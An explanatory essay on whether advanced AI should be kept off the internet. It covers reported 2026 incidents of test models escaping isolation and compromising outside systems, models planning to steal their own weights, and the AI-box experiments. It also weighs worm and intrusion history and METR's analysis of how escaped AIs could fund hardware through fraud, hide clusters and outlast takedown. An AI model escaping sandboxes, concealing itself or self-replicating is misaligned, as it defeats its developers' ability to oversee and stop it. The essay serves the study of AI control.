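# Is it necessary to seal advanced AI off from the internet?

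## What sealing off means, and the two sides of the dispute

Sealing off an artificial intelligence (AI) system means keeping it from sending data to, or acting on, computers outside a set boundary. People have argued about the idea for more than twenty years, mostly as a thought experiment about machines nobody had built. It became a practical matter in 2026, after several developers disclosed that their AI models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. On 13 October some 400 scientists published an open letter asking for certain models to be kept off the internet for now. Landymore (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, singled out two signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on deep learning underlies today's chatbots. Ten days after the letter, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that it had moved the training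 of its most advanced models offline.

In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), the 420 signatories want organisations to "initially default to airgapping cyber-capable models". Airgapping means disconnecting a model from every outside network, and cyber-capable models are those that are good at hacking. The signatories treat this as a stopgap, and they want an international body to work out methods that allow more outside contact. They don't take a side on whether the recent incidents happened because the models failed to behave as their makers intended, which is a failure of alignment, or because the companies neglected ordinary computer security. They want work on both problems.

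People who want AI sealed off often fear that a system that got out could copy itself from computer to computer and hide. Others call this an overreaction because they think somebody would notice such a system and remove it.

### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a very large set of numbers together with a recipe for using them. During training, the developer's computers adjust the numbers repeatedly until the model does well at its tasks. The finished numbers, called weights, are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. Anyone may download the file for an open-weight model, so nobody can seal such a model off after its release.

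By itself, a model only turns an input into an output, typically text into text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The agent's software passes each result back to the model, which picks the next step, so the system can take many steps towards a goal on its own.

To run somewhere else, a copy needs the weights file, hardware with enough memory and speed, electricity, and a network connection if it is to affect anything beyond that one machine. The hardware is the difficult part. A worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, can be small and need little computing power, but large models need specialised chips, as the security engineer Chris Rohlf points out in *AI Replication* (2024). Rohlf adds that an agent could rent computing power instead of stealing it. He thinks a single reward for reporting a software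 flaw might pay for several months of it, depending on the workload, and that an agent could accept lower accuracy to make its resources last.

An escaped AI is a system running or acting outside its developer's control, whether it left by itself or somebody released it. Its weights may have gone to another machine, where it can keep running even if the developer shuts down its own computers. Or the weights may still be on the developer's computers while an agent acts on somebody else's systems over the network, in which case the developer can halt the agent by shutting those computers down. A system can also escape control without leaving the developer's data centre. A rogue deployment consists of copies of an AI running without permission or oversight, possibly inside that data centre.

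### How tight, and when

Sealing comes in degrees. The strictest form is an air gap, where a computer has no network connection to the outside, though people can still carry things in and out.

OpenAI's new training arrangement is looser than complete isolation. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the company's models now use a stored copy of the web instead of the live one. The models can look things up but cannot act on live websites. The company said publicly that complete isolation is not feasible at present because some of its monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

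A sandbox is more common. It is a closed software environment that, if it works, lets an AI act without affecting anything outside. Developers often allow access to a few outside services, such as a server from which the agent can download software. Each exception grants outbound access, meaning permission for a program inside the sandbox to contact systems outside it, and gives the developer one more thing to secure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a sensible standard that breaking one workload or one supporting service should not, by itself, be enough to reach the internet. At the least restrictive end of the scale, an agent browses, sends messages and runs code online much as a person would.

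How tight the seal should be depends on the model's stage of development and use. During training, a model may not yet have completed its safety training, which OpenAI's October announcement, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, gives as one way research differs from public use. During testing, the developer may deliberately switch safeguards off to find out the worst the model can do. The company's own staff then use the model, often as an agent with access to internal systems, before it is released to the public. OpenAI's November 2026 plan, *Managing frontier AI risk*, combines training and testing into one research stage and relies on sandboxes there. It relies on alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and on protection against misuse at scale for public use.

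Even a developer that has just taken its training offline does not propose to seal its products, and could hardly do so. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that nearly all the usefulness of weights comes from using them online, because customers must be able to send requests to the machines that hold them. A chatbot can answer a question without outbound access to other systems. But many current products search the web, read their users' email and run code, and companies built them to do so because customers pay for it. The dispute is therefore mostly about the stages before release, and about models with unusual hacking ability.

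### The case for "overreaction"

The view that somebody would notice and remove an escaped AI rests on four claims, and it needs all of them.

1. Spreading makes noise, such as odd network traffic, strange logins or an unexplained bill for computing.
2. Somebody sees the noise and understands it.
3. They see it in time, before the copies have done serious harm or grown too many to chase.
4. They can remove every copy, or at least every copy that matters.

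Rohlf's account of internet worms supports this side's second and fourth claims. Worms that swept the whole internet were common until the 2010s, and some early ones reached a double-digit percentage of all connected machines within hours. Rohlf attributes their later decline partly to faster repair of software flaws, better detection, organised efforts to neutralise outbreaks as they happened, and a more varied population of computers. He concluded that the likelihood of self-replication, an AI setting up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help, was "extremely low in the short to medium term".

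But another item on his list supports the other side. Attackers moved away from worms partly because worms are noisy and the attackers preferred stealth. If so, the noise comes from the way worms spread, and an intruder with a reason to stay hidden can spread another way.

The essay is also out of date. In October 2024 Rohlf could write that no existing model had the hacking skill needed to escape. But in July 2026 OpenAI's test models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Rohlf did better on sandboxes. He considered an agent's own sandbox the more tangible near-term worry, because the agent can study it from the inside, and he wanted every agent to run in one. He doubts that AI will spread across the internet, but he does not oppose sealing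 it off.

On the first claim, *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* proposes a kill switch that trips when a process uses too much computing power, which would also serve as an early warning. This would work best where someone monitors the machines' computing use, which is much more likely in a commercial data centre than on a neglected office server.

The third claim, about time, depends heavily on where the AI is. A developer can act quickly when the AI is running on its own systems. In August 2026 OpenAI set a goal of raising an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces worrying activity. By November it had a mechanism to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Those figures don't apply to a copy on a stranger's computer. The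 machine's owner, or a security firm that happens to look, would have to notice it, and they might not know what a stray AI looks like.

Some people conclude that sealing off is an overreaction without making any of these four claims, because they think the danger is remote. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argued that AI firms were not close to building a system that could threaten humanity, so researchers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. About a year later, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own risk framework. That evidence makes remoteness a poor reason for leaving such a model online during testing, though it does not settle whether AI endangers humanity.

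### The case that one copy is enough

The opposing argument, which has fewer steps, is that a capable system can spread slowly, its activity can look like ordinary traffic, and only one of its copies needs to survive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for most of this in *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI smarter than people would have a strong incentive to conceal its plans until it was too late for anyone to respond. Its developer might not notice when it became able to escape, or when it did. By the time the operators noticed, its code could be running in a rogue state's data centre, or as smaller, more efficient copies on stolen computers. They also doubt that companies would act on a warning. When developers saw models plan to steal their own weights, they write, the developers found reasons to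 dismiss each incident, on the grounds that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test was contrived.

This argument is about a system that does not exist yet, and it includes no numbers. It depends on how small a copy could get and still be dangerous, and on how long it could stay hidden, both of which people could measure.

*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a conversation with officials at the British foreign ministry, gives a more mechanical version. It lists six properties that make any system hard to switch off, with examples from pandemics to banks, and several bear directly on the four claims above. Rapid growth keeps people from noticing in time, and imperceptibility keeps them from noticing at all. Redundancy prevents complete removal because many points all have to fail. If enough people depend on a system, some will resist switching it off. The other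 two properties are active defence and expansion, and the essay pays special attention to expansion because it strengthens the rest. Things that replicate tend to be imperceptible at first and then suddenly everywhere. If the number of copies doubles at a steady pace, twenty doublings turn one copy into about a million, but for the first half of that time there are never more than about a thousand.

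*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* gives the most vivid account of the claim about a single survivor, based on a scenario exercise in Washington in which its author took part. In the game, the AI went rogue openly, and the players shut it down internationally, even unplugging the servers. They had noticed the problem easily but still lost, because locking everything down took a few months and by then a very capable copy was hiding on a few computers. However, the game reflects what its players and designers found plausible, and nobody had to make a hidden copy work on real hardware.

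Gruetzemacher (2026), who studies how to manage incidents in which people lose control of an AI, separates cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from cases where it would be "impossible". People who call sealing off an overreaction are betting that control could be regained after an escape, even if doing so were extremely costly. The other side thinks regaining control could be impossible, and even a low probability of an irreversible event can justify a burdensome precaution.

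### What each side has to defend

At first sight the burden of proof looks uneven, because one side needs all four claims to be true, while the other needs to refute only one. If each claim independently had a nine in ten chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about two in three.

But the opposing case also requires several things to all happen. The AI has to get out, and then it has to stay hidden while it finds and keeps hardware it can run on. Then the surviving copy has to grow back into something harmful. A copy that stays hidden by never doing anything is no threat, and most of what would make it dangerous (making more copies, getting more computing power and money, breaking into systems) might also expose it.

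Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an escaped AI could grow fast enough to matter but quietly enough to go unnoticed. Those who want sealing must argue that systems developers have now or will have soon could do this. Critics who call sealing an overreaction must argue either that it is impossible or that defenders could clean up afterwards. Neither side can settle the question by reasoning only about worms or only about superintelligence.

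### The box, and Alice

A third position is that sealing has little value whichever side is right about hiding, because a very capable AI would act through the people who use its answers. This position comes from an older argument about keeping an "AI in a box".

Yudkowsky set that argument out as a dialogue in 2002. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single communications channel to the programmers. The other replies that this might work for an AI less clever than people, but a cleverer one would talk its keepers into letting it out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky wrote that "Humans are not secure systems". To test the argument, he played the AI by text chat against a volunteer gatekeeper, who had to keep talking for at least two hours and could always say no. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Russell stood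 to win ten dollars if he held out, and McFadzean twenty.

Yudkowsky won both games. *AI-Box Experiment*, an unsigned history of the tests, reports that he later played three more, winning one and losing two. The players agreed never to reveal what they said to each other, so nobody else can judge how he won, and he called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They show that some people who had resolved to keep the box shut opened it, but they are little evidence of how trained staff would act, or a committee, which the rules excluded.

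The rules Yudkowsky wrote down afterwards also required the gatekeeper to let the AI out knowingly. The AI did not win if the gatekeeper merely accepted a complex blueprint from it, even one that a real AI could obviously use to escape. Yet the blueprint is the escape route that matters most in the argument Yudkowsky and Soares make now, in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They suppose that the AI may talk to only one person, Alice, and that everybody hopes to get miraculous technology from it through her. Alice must then carry out many steps she does not fully understand, to build things no human could have designed. The AI can therefore act in the world through her without persuading her to let it out. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that burying the computers under a dozen metres of concrete would make the AI safe but also useless, and they think any use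 of it would make it unsafe again.

They add that the whole debate came to look quaint because developers rushed to connect their systems to the internet. They also wrote that models get no internet access during training, but this was wrong about at least OpenAI, which evidently had live access to switch off in October 2026. That change brought back a form of sealing off for unfinished models. OpenAI's stated reasons, in IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), were the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure.

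The Alice argument weakens the case for sealing considerably when a system is far cleverer than its users and is working on inventions nobody can check. But some answers are easier to check than to produce, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. Alice is also slow, and there is only one of her, whereas an agent with free internet access can try thousands of machines in an afternoon. And the 2002 dialogue already allowed that a box might hold an AI below human level. So someone can agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligence and still sign the October letter about the models of 2026.

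### Four questions for any case

Incidents and experiments can test parts of this dispute if readers ask the same four questions about each. The first is whether the developer or the victim noticed the intrusion, or an outsider found it by chance. The second is how much time passed between the intrusion and its discovery, which security specialists call the dwell time. A long dwell time counts against the claim that defenders notice in time. The third is whether the intruder was completely removed. A takedown can mean deleting unwanted software from a computer or cutting off the computer or account that runs it, and either may leave copies elsewhere. The fourth is what the case did not test. For example, a laboratory may have left out the defenders, or a worm may not have tried to hide. Known cases are also biased because they exclude intruders that nobody noticed.

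## Computer worms and hidden intrusions before AI

Both sides cite ordinary malicious software. Rohlf pointed to the decline of worms, and people on the other side can point to spies who stayed in government networks for most of a year. When a program spreads as fast as it can, people usually notice it within hours or days, while a quiet intruder can last for months or years. Defenders have been much worse at removing malicious programs than at noticing them.

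### Fast worms: Morris and Shai-Hulud

The first worm to disrupt the internet started on a Cornell University computer at about 5 p.m. on 2 November 1988, according to Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, which bases its chronology on emails and other people's reports. The internet then had about 60,000 computers. The first sites reported trouble at 9 p.m., according to GAO (1989), the auditing office of the US Congress. By 5 a.m. the next day, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had worked out some first steps to stop the worm, and by Friday evening, two days after it started, most sites were rid of it. A few copies kept trying to infect machines until early December.

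People noticed the worm because their computers ground to a halt, so its discovery is not good evidence that somebody would notice a quieter intrusion. At the University of Utah, a measure of how busy the main machine was normally stayed below 10, but it reached 100. The worm checked for other copies on the same machine, but one copy in seven skipped the check, and Spafford thinks this was probably the main reason that copies piled up. Evidence at the trial of the man who wrote the worm left little doubt that he had meant it to be hard to spot, so the slowdown was largely a mistake. Experts told GAO that a slightly improved version could have gone undetected for weeks.

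Even people who noticed the slowdown didn't always understand it. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, found his machines overloaded at 7:30 in the morning, took it for a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. Many sites protected themselves by disconnecting from the internet, which also cut them off from the warnings and repairs that others were sending. One warning posted at 3:34 in the morning took well over a day to arrive.

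Robert T. Morris, whose father was chief scientist at the government's National Computer Security Center, wrote the worm. *The New York Times* named him within days. A court convicted him in January 1990, and he got three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 apparently comes from applying the estimated infection rate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a tenth of its machines, to the whole internet. GAO reports that a Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated 1,000 to 3,000.

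Defenders now respond to worms much faster, as the recent Shai-Hulud worm shows. Programmers usually download some of their code as ready-made pieces, called packages, from public registries such as npm, the largest for the language JavaScript. Shai-Hulud stole developers' passwords and access keys and used them to publish infected versions of those developers' own packages. Ampcus Cyber's *500+ npm Packages Poisoned in Shai-Hulud Worm Attack* dates the first infected packages to 17:58 universal time on 14 September 2025. GitHub, which runs npm, heard about the worm on the same date. It removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that carried the worm's known traces, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025).

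Shai-Hulud wasn't really hidden, though, since it uploaded the stolen credentials to a public page named after it, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, named no culprit.

GitHub's quick removal in 2025 stopped that outbreak, as far as anyone can tell, but it did not stop people from reusing the code and the idea. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that on 4 August 2026 attackers took over a developer's account and released a variant that had infected more than 430 packages by the next day. In September, after a gap of 111 days, the security firm Aikido found an already documented Shai-Hulud program in four new npm releases. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the old code had slipped past npm's malware scanning.

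### Quiet intruders: Stuxnet and SolarWinds

Stuxnet was a worm designed to sabotage an industrial plant by reprogramming the controllers that run its machinery, according to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011). The target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and most people who have studied the matter believe that the United States and Israel made the worm. Development had begun by 2005 and a version was in use by November 2007, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet computer virus much older than once thought*. VirusBlokAda, an anti-virus firm in Belarus, first detected Stuxnet more than two and a half years later, in late June 2010 (The Register, 2010).

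The 2007 version of Stuxnet had only one, fairly limited, way of spreading, and nobody recognised it even when someone submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service that November. The versions released from June 2009 spread much more readily, and VirusBlokAda caught them after about a year. By the end of September 2010 they had reached more than 100,000 computers, over 60,000 of them in Iran, according to MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011). The code was written to stop infecting new machines after a date in June 2012.

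More spreading did bring discovery sooner, as people who call sealing an overreaction would expect, but it still took a year, even though the program was copying itself the whole time. Stuxnet doesn't fit neatly with either the conspicuous worms or the hidden spying programs, and it is the closest case in this record to what supporters of sealing fear.

The SolarWinds intrusion is a purer case of hiding. SolarWinds sold Orion, software that large organisations used to manage their networks. Intruders got into the company in September 2019, and from March 2020 it unknowingly sent its customers updates that contained a hidden way in. The security firm FireEye discovered the intrusion in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own systems. By then the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for about fifteen months, and inside some of its customers for up to nine. In April 2021 the US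 government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Up to 18,000 customers had installed the tainted update, but the intruders broke further into very few of their networks. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. This restraint probably helped the intruders stay hidden, but it also means we can learn little from SolarWinds about an intruder that has to keep growing.

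After FireEye published its findings, the US government told its agencies to disconnect the affected software immediately, and security companies disabled the channel that the tainted update used. Neither step removed the other footholds the intruders had already set up in the networks they cared about most, so the organisations running those networks had to search each one individually.

### Crossing an air gap

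Natanz was probably not connected to the internet, according to the Iran Times, so the attackers seem to have gone through organisations that exchanged files with it. The security company Symantec traced a sample of about 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* adds that all the infections in the sample began on ten computers. One site had three initial infections, and Symantec suspected that someone had plugged the same USB stick into three machines. The attackers could then wait for an employee or a contractor to carry the worm into Natanz.

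An air gap therefore protects a computer only as well as the people who carry things across it do. Still, this one made the attack much harder. According to Symantec, the attackers targeted three organisations once, one twice and one three times between June 2009 and May 2010. They also had to let the worm spread well beyond the plant, which probably led to its discovery.

Stuxnet is also an imperfect guide to sealing in an AI. Its makers planned for it to get into an isolated network, not out of one, and it fitted easily on a USB stick. For a model to leave an air-gapped computer, someone would have to carry out its weights, which is unlikely to happen by accident with a large model because the file is so big. The model could more easily get out a small program hidden in something its users wanted, and that program might do damage even though it wouldn't be a copy of the AI.

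### How long intruders go unnoticed

The best-known figures on dwell time, the time an intruder goes undetected, come from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google that investigates break-ins for its clients. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the cases the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The victim found the first evidence in 52% of cases, outsiders told the victim in 34%, and the attackers told the victim in the remaining 14%.

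Ransomware criminals, who typically lock up a victim's files and demand payment, reveal themselves because they want money. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the criminals. These cases lower the median time to detection, but they are weak evidence of whether defenders can find an intruder who wants to stay hidden. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as IT staff. For cases involving stealthy software called BRICKSTORM, the average was 393 days.

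Many organisations keep their activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find an intruder who has been there for a year, the record of how the break-in happened is gone.

The 122-day figure is a better starting point for the dispute about AI than the 14-day one, since the worry is about a system with a reason to hide. It isn't a forecast, because the intruders were skilled people, often backed by a government, who picked victims they thought they could fool. But it makes the claim that defenders would notice in time look rather optimistic for any AI as careful as a good spy.

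### The intruders nobody found

These figures leave out intrusions that nobody discovered, because Mandiant can measure dwell time only when someone catches the intruder and the victim then calls Mandiant.

Suppose, for example, that intruders break into 100 companies. Sixty eventually find out, half of them within 14 days, and the other 40 never do. A report on the known cases would give a median dwell time of 14 days, though only 30 of the 100 companies found their intruder that quickly. The median for all 100 is the time it took to make the fiftieth discovery, which might be many months. If fewer than half of the companies ever found out, the median for all 100 would be undefined, even if the published median were short.

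The published median dwell time can even rise when defenders improve, because they find more of the old, well-hidden intrusions. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 days to 14 largely to espionage and to the North Korean workers. We can't tell from the median whether there were more of these intrusions in 2025 or investigators caught a larger share of them.

Stuxnet nearly stayed out of the record. If its makers had stuck with the 2007 version, which spread very little, it might never have been discovered.

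This problem limits what the "overreaction" side can conclude from history. "We have always caught them" is true by definition of the intrusions we know about. Nobody knows how many go undiscovered, so the other side also needs evidence if it argues that there must be many. Such evidence could include how often investigators find an old intrusion while looking for something else. FireEye found the SolarWinds intrusion in much this way.

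### Conficker, six years on

Conficker is the best case for studying removal because defenders did nearly everything else right. Researchers detected the worm in November 2008, very soon after it appeared. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, but in January 2009 a third of all machines still didn't have the patch. Conficker turned the machines it infected into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that someone can control remotely.

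Microsoft, internet authorities, anti-virus firms and academics then formed a working group to cut the botnet off from its owners. Every day the infected machines tried to contact a fresh list of internet addresses for instructions, so the group worked out the lists in advance and took over or blocked the addresses. The group made two mistakes in March 2009, and the attackers updated part of the botnet. In April they used it to sell fake anti-virus software, which close to a million people bought. After that, the attackers more or less abandoned it. In 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the fake anti-virus scheme. But the worm's creators seem to have got away. Cluley wrote in *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* that they were still at large and that, as far as he knew, nobody had collected Microsoft's $250,000 reward.

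Infected machines kept contacting the addresses that the defenders had taken over, which also made it possible to count them. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used logs of these contacts from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure the clean-up in 62 countries. The number of infections grew until about the end of 2010, long after the repair was available, and then slowly declined. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of the period. This is probably an undercount, since firewalls stopped some infected machines from contacting the addresses.

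In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, which halves it about every year and a half. At that rate, a million infected machines would take roughly thirty years to fall to one. This extrapolation is crude, since people throw old computers away, but it shows why removing most infections does little to address the worry that a single copy will survive.

Why didn't people clean up their machines? Asghari and colleagues found several reasons:

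- Some owners ignored repeated warnings from their internet provider, and others cleaned their machines and soon caught the worm again. Two North American providers told the researchers this.
- Infections were far more common where many people used unlicensed software. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often switch off automatic updates, for fear that an update will disable the copy.
- The worm itself disabled updates and popular anti-virus programs.
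- Providers had little reason to spend money on it. The botnet no longer took orders from anyone, so some of them may have decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

Several countries, including Germany and Japan, had set up national centres to help people clean infected machines. The researchers expected faster clean-up in these countries but found no sign of it. They also found that in many countries Conficker was disappearing more slowly than the vulnerable versions of Windows it ran on. Its victims replaced their computers later than most people did.

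The infected machines also posed a risk. The researchers found that about 15% of the internet addresses in a newer, more dangerous botnet also appeared in Conficker's logs. Computers that nobody maintains tend to be compromised by more than one intruder.

Professionals can also fail to remove a worm. Some companies hit by Shai-Hulud had been using their own infected packages internally, so they risked starting the infection again when they rebuilt a system and brought it back online. The security firm Sygnia, which handled some of these cases, advises victims to rebuild from sources they know to be clean, according to IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026).

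The Conficker worm was tolerable because defenders had cut it off from its owners, and without orders the infected machines mostly did nothing. Cutting off communication might not stop an escaped AI that had taken its weights with it, because it would need no orders from outside.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The most obvious difference between a worm and an AI model is size. The part of the Morris worm that first landed on a new machine was 99 lines of code. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes most of a day. A defender is much more likely to notice that transfer than one of a few pages of text.

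Hardware matters even more. Conficker could run on any unprotected Windows computer, and it survived on neglected ones, mostly on home internet connections. Those machines lack the specialised chips that a large model needs, and people who pay for such chips usually want to know how they are being used. An escaped AI would therefore be easier to track down than Conficker was, unless a much smaller model would be enough. That possibility is why Anthropic's 2026 study of AI on cheap household devices matters.

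A worm can only do what its author wrote, so once defenders understand one copy, a single repair or blocking rule works everywhere. The people at Berkeley relied on this in 1988, and GitHub relied on it in 2025. Conficker changed only when its owners sent it an update, and it stopped changing when the working group cut them off. An AI that can write code could change its methods without an update from anyone, and it could read the published advice on how to find it. In two laboratory experiments in 2026, researchers tested some of these abilities directly by having AI systems copy themselves from one computer to another.

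Human intruders are a better comparison for a capable AI than worms are. They adapt, they hold back when spreading further would expose them, and those behind the SolarWinds breach went undetected for many months. But the SolarWinds intruders had an advantage that an escaped AI would lack, because they could do their thinking in an office in their own country, where no victim could stop them, and only had to leave small programs on other people's machines. A developer could shut down an AI running on its computers, and an AI that moved its weights elsewhere would have to keep someone's expensive hardware running without the owner noticing.

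## METR's 2024 estimate of whether escaped AI could keep itself running

An escaped AI that paid for its own hardware wouldn't need to hide from the hardware's owner. METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined whether this could work in practice in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published on 12 November 2024. It found no decisive barrier to escaped AI growing into a population that could do as much work as thousands or even millions of people. METR based this finding on reasoning about markets and conversations with specialists, because no model in 2024 was capable enough for a direct test.

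### From escape to a lasting population

METR's scenario begins when a model's weights leave the developer's control. The model can copy itself out, a thief can steal the weights, or the developer can publish them, in which case no escape is needed. Copies then run with nobody in charge of them, earn money and spend it on hardware to run more copies. They also have to evade the authorities long enough to do serious harm.

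As one way escaped AIs could earn money, METR considered fraud in which criminals pose by email as a boss or supplier to get an employee to send them a payment. If escaped AIs took 5% of this market, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The 5% is an assumption, so the estimate shows that the market is big enough, but not whether an AI could win that share from the criminals who have it now. Fraud also attracts attention, because victims complain and banks trace payments.

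Buying hardware is awkward for an AI because it isn't a legal person. METR thought an AI could probably use front companies to get past basic identity checks. Another possibility was buying the graphics cards that shops sell to video game players. METR estimated that these cards made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running AI models.

An income of $200 million a year could support roughly 40,000 agents working around the clock, based on hardware needs that Hjalmar Wijk, a METR researcher, had worked out in an online discussion earlier that year. Wijk imagined a model with 10 terabytes of weights, spread over 20 servers with eight specialised chips each. With an ordinary connection between the servers, it might produce 15,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, enough for 300 agents at once if each uses 50 tokens a second. At a dollar an hour per chip, $200 million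 would rent nearly 23,000 chips for a year, or about 140 of these set-ups. This calculation assumes that all the income is spent on rent, and many of the agents would be busy committing the fraud. METR's figure of "thousands" is still plausible if the AI can earn that much, though most of the doubt is about whether it can.

METR also asked whether the authorities could shut such a population down. After speaking to specialists, it concluded that agents who competently used known anonymity methods could probably hide most of their computing clusters. This assumes the clusters are small and separate. Wijk pointed out that a single cluster wouldn't draw much power and could sit in an ordinary office building. If dozens or hundreds of groups ran their own clusters, finding one would not lead investigators to the others. He compared the groups to insurgents and hacker networks, which governments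 have struggled to eliminate even with enormous resources.

The argument depends heavily on the AI copies protecting their anonymity competently. Human criminals know about anonymity too, and many get caught through a slip. Copies of one model might also all make the same slip, so investigators who understood one cluster would know what to look for in the rest. Wijk answered that each group would have enough labour to work out its own security measures. That may be right for a very capable model, but this part of the argument has the least evidence behind it.

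METR nevertheless made separate testing for rogue replication a lower priority. Wijk's earlier comments help explain that choice. He thought escaped AIs would be hard to eliminate, but he did not claim that they could obtain even 5% of the world's AI chips. He expected governments and companies to block their access to most of the supply, and to get better at this over time. He also did not think that the skills needed to survive would be enough to cause a disaster.

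Evaluators measure many of the relevant skills anyway, such as writing software and working through long tasks. In its later report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR assessed rogue replication together with the risk that AI automates AI research. It judged both risks low, partly from a general measure of ability, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For this model, that was about 2 hours 42 minutes.

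### Neglected danger or sideshow?

The discussion Wijk took part in was about *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024), a post from 31 May 2024. Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon, both at the French Center for AI Safety, argued that hardly anyone was working on a danger that might become irreversible. By "adaptation" they meant that the AI could change itself to cope with new obstacles, including people trying to remove it.

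METR reasoned that if renting a chip costs a dollar an hour and an AI can reliably earn more than that, it can pay for another copy, which can do the same. METR expected this growth to level off eventually, but by then people all over the world could have downloaded the weights, and copies could lie dormant on private computers. Shutting down the internet would cut off the logistics that feed cities, and afterwards one surviving copy could start multiplying again.

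Segerie estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to replicate, hide and resist shutdown would cause a gradual and irreversible loss of human control. He was much less sure about the first such systems, which he thought might be "very dumb" and easy enough to stop once they became a nuisance. He guessed that AI might acquire the ability within six months to five years, and he wanted a treaty to stop the technology from spreading.

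Richard Ngo, who then worked on AI governance at OpenAI, replied that he thought "the opposite". He argued that an escaped AI would operate on the fringes of society, constantly evading attempts to shut it down. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models, with far less computing power. If it grew rich enough to compete, its spending would attract the police. Ngo accepted that a superintelligence could manage all this. For models of roughly human ability, he was more worried about the millions of copies that people would deploy on purpose, some in very sensitive jobs.

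Wijk agreed with Ngo that escaped AIs could not normally compete with companies that had many more chips. He claimed only that such AIs might be difficult to shut down completely, even with a concerted worldwide effort. Ngo thought it would be fairly easy to stop them from paying for computing power. Wijk disagreed because he could buy or rent chips from many places with hardly any checks. Another reader reported renting 24 chips the week before without providing proof of identity.

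Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the best explanation in the exchange of how a small population of escaped AIs could do harm if nobody could get rid of it. Governments might one day want to slow AI development down, and escaped AIs would ignore the slowdown and could catch up. He guessed that powerful escaped AIs might make a serious attempt to slow down 20% less likely to work. Ngo replied that a world capable of pausing AI development could easily throttle the escaped AIs as well. But throttling them seems harder than a pause, which needs the cooperation of a modest number of companies with enormous data centres, because it would mean reaching small clusters whose owners nobody can identify.

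The "point of no return" also depends on evolution. Grey and Segerie argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that copies better at surviving and resisting interference will replace the others until people can no longer restore control. They judged GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, to be well below the ability this would take. The argument also has a gap, because natural selection needs variation and copying a file normally produces an identical file. The differences would have to come from agents rewriting their own instructions and code or retraining their weights. Ngo objected in 2024 that evolution is slow compared with deliberate design. Segerie conceded the point and said he expected much of the improvement to come from people who build and share open AI software.

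### The race between copying and takedown

Much of this dispute is about whether an escaped AI could make new copies of itself faster than others take them down. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states that a population of copies can persist under that condition, but gives no numbers for either rate. A simple model shows how much the outcome depends on these rates.

Suppose each copy creates *s* new copies a day on average, and defenders remove a share *r* of all copies each day. The population then changes by a fraction *s* − *r* per day, growing if *s* is larger than *r* and shrinking if it is smaller. If it starts at *N*₀ copies, it has about *N*₀ × e^((*s* − *r*)*t*) after *t* days. It doubles or halves in roughly 70 days divided by the daily percentage change.

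| New copies per copy per day (*s*) | Share removed per day (*r*) | Daily change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | +5% | doubles in about 14 days |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | −2% | halves in about 35 days |
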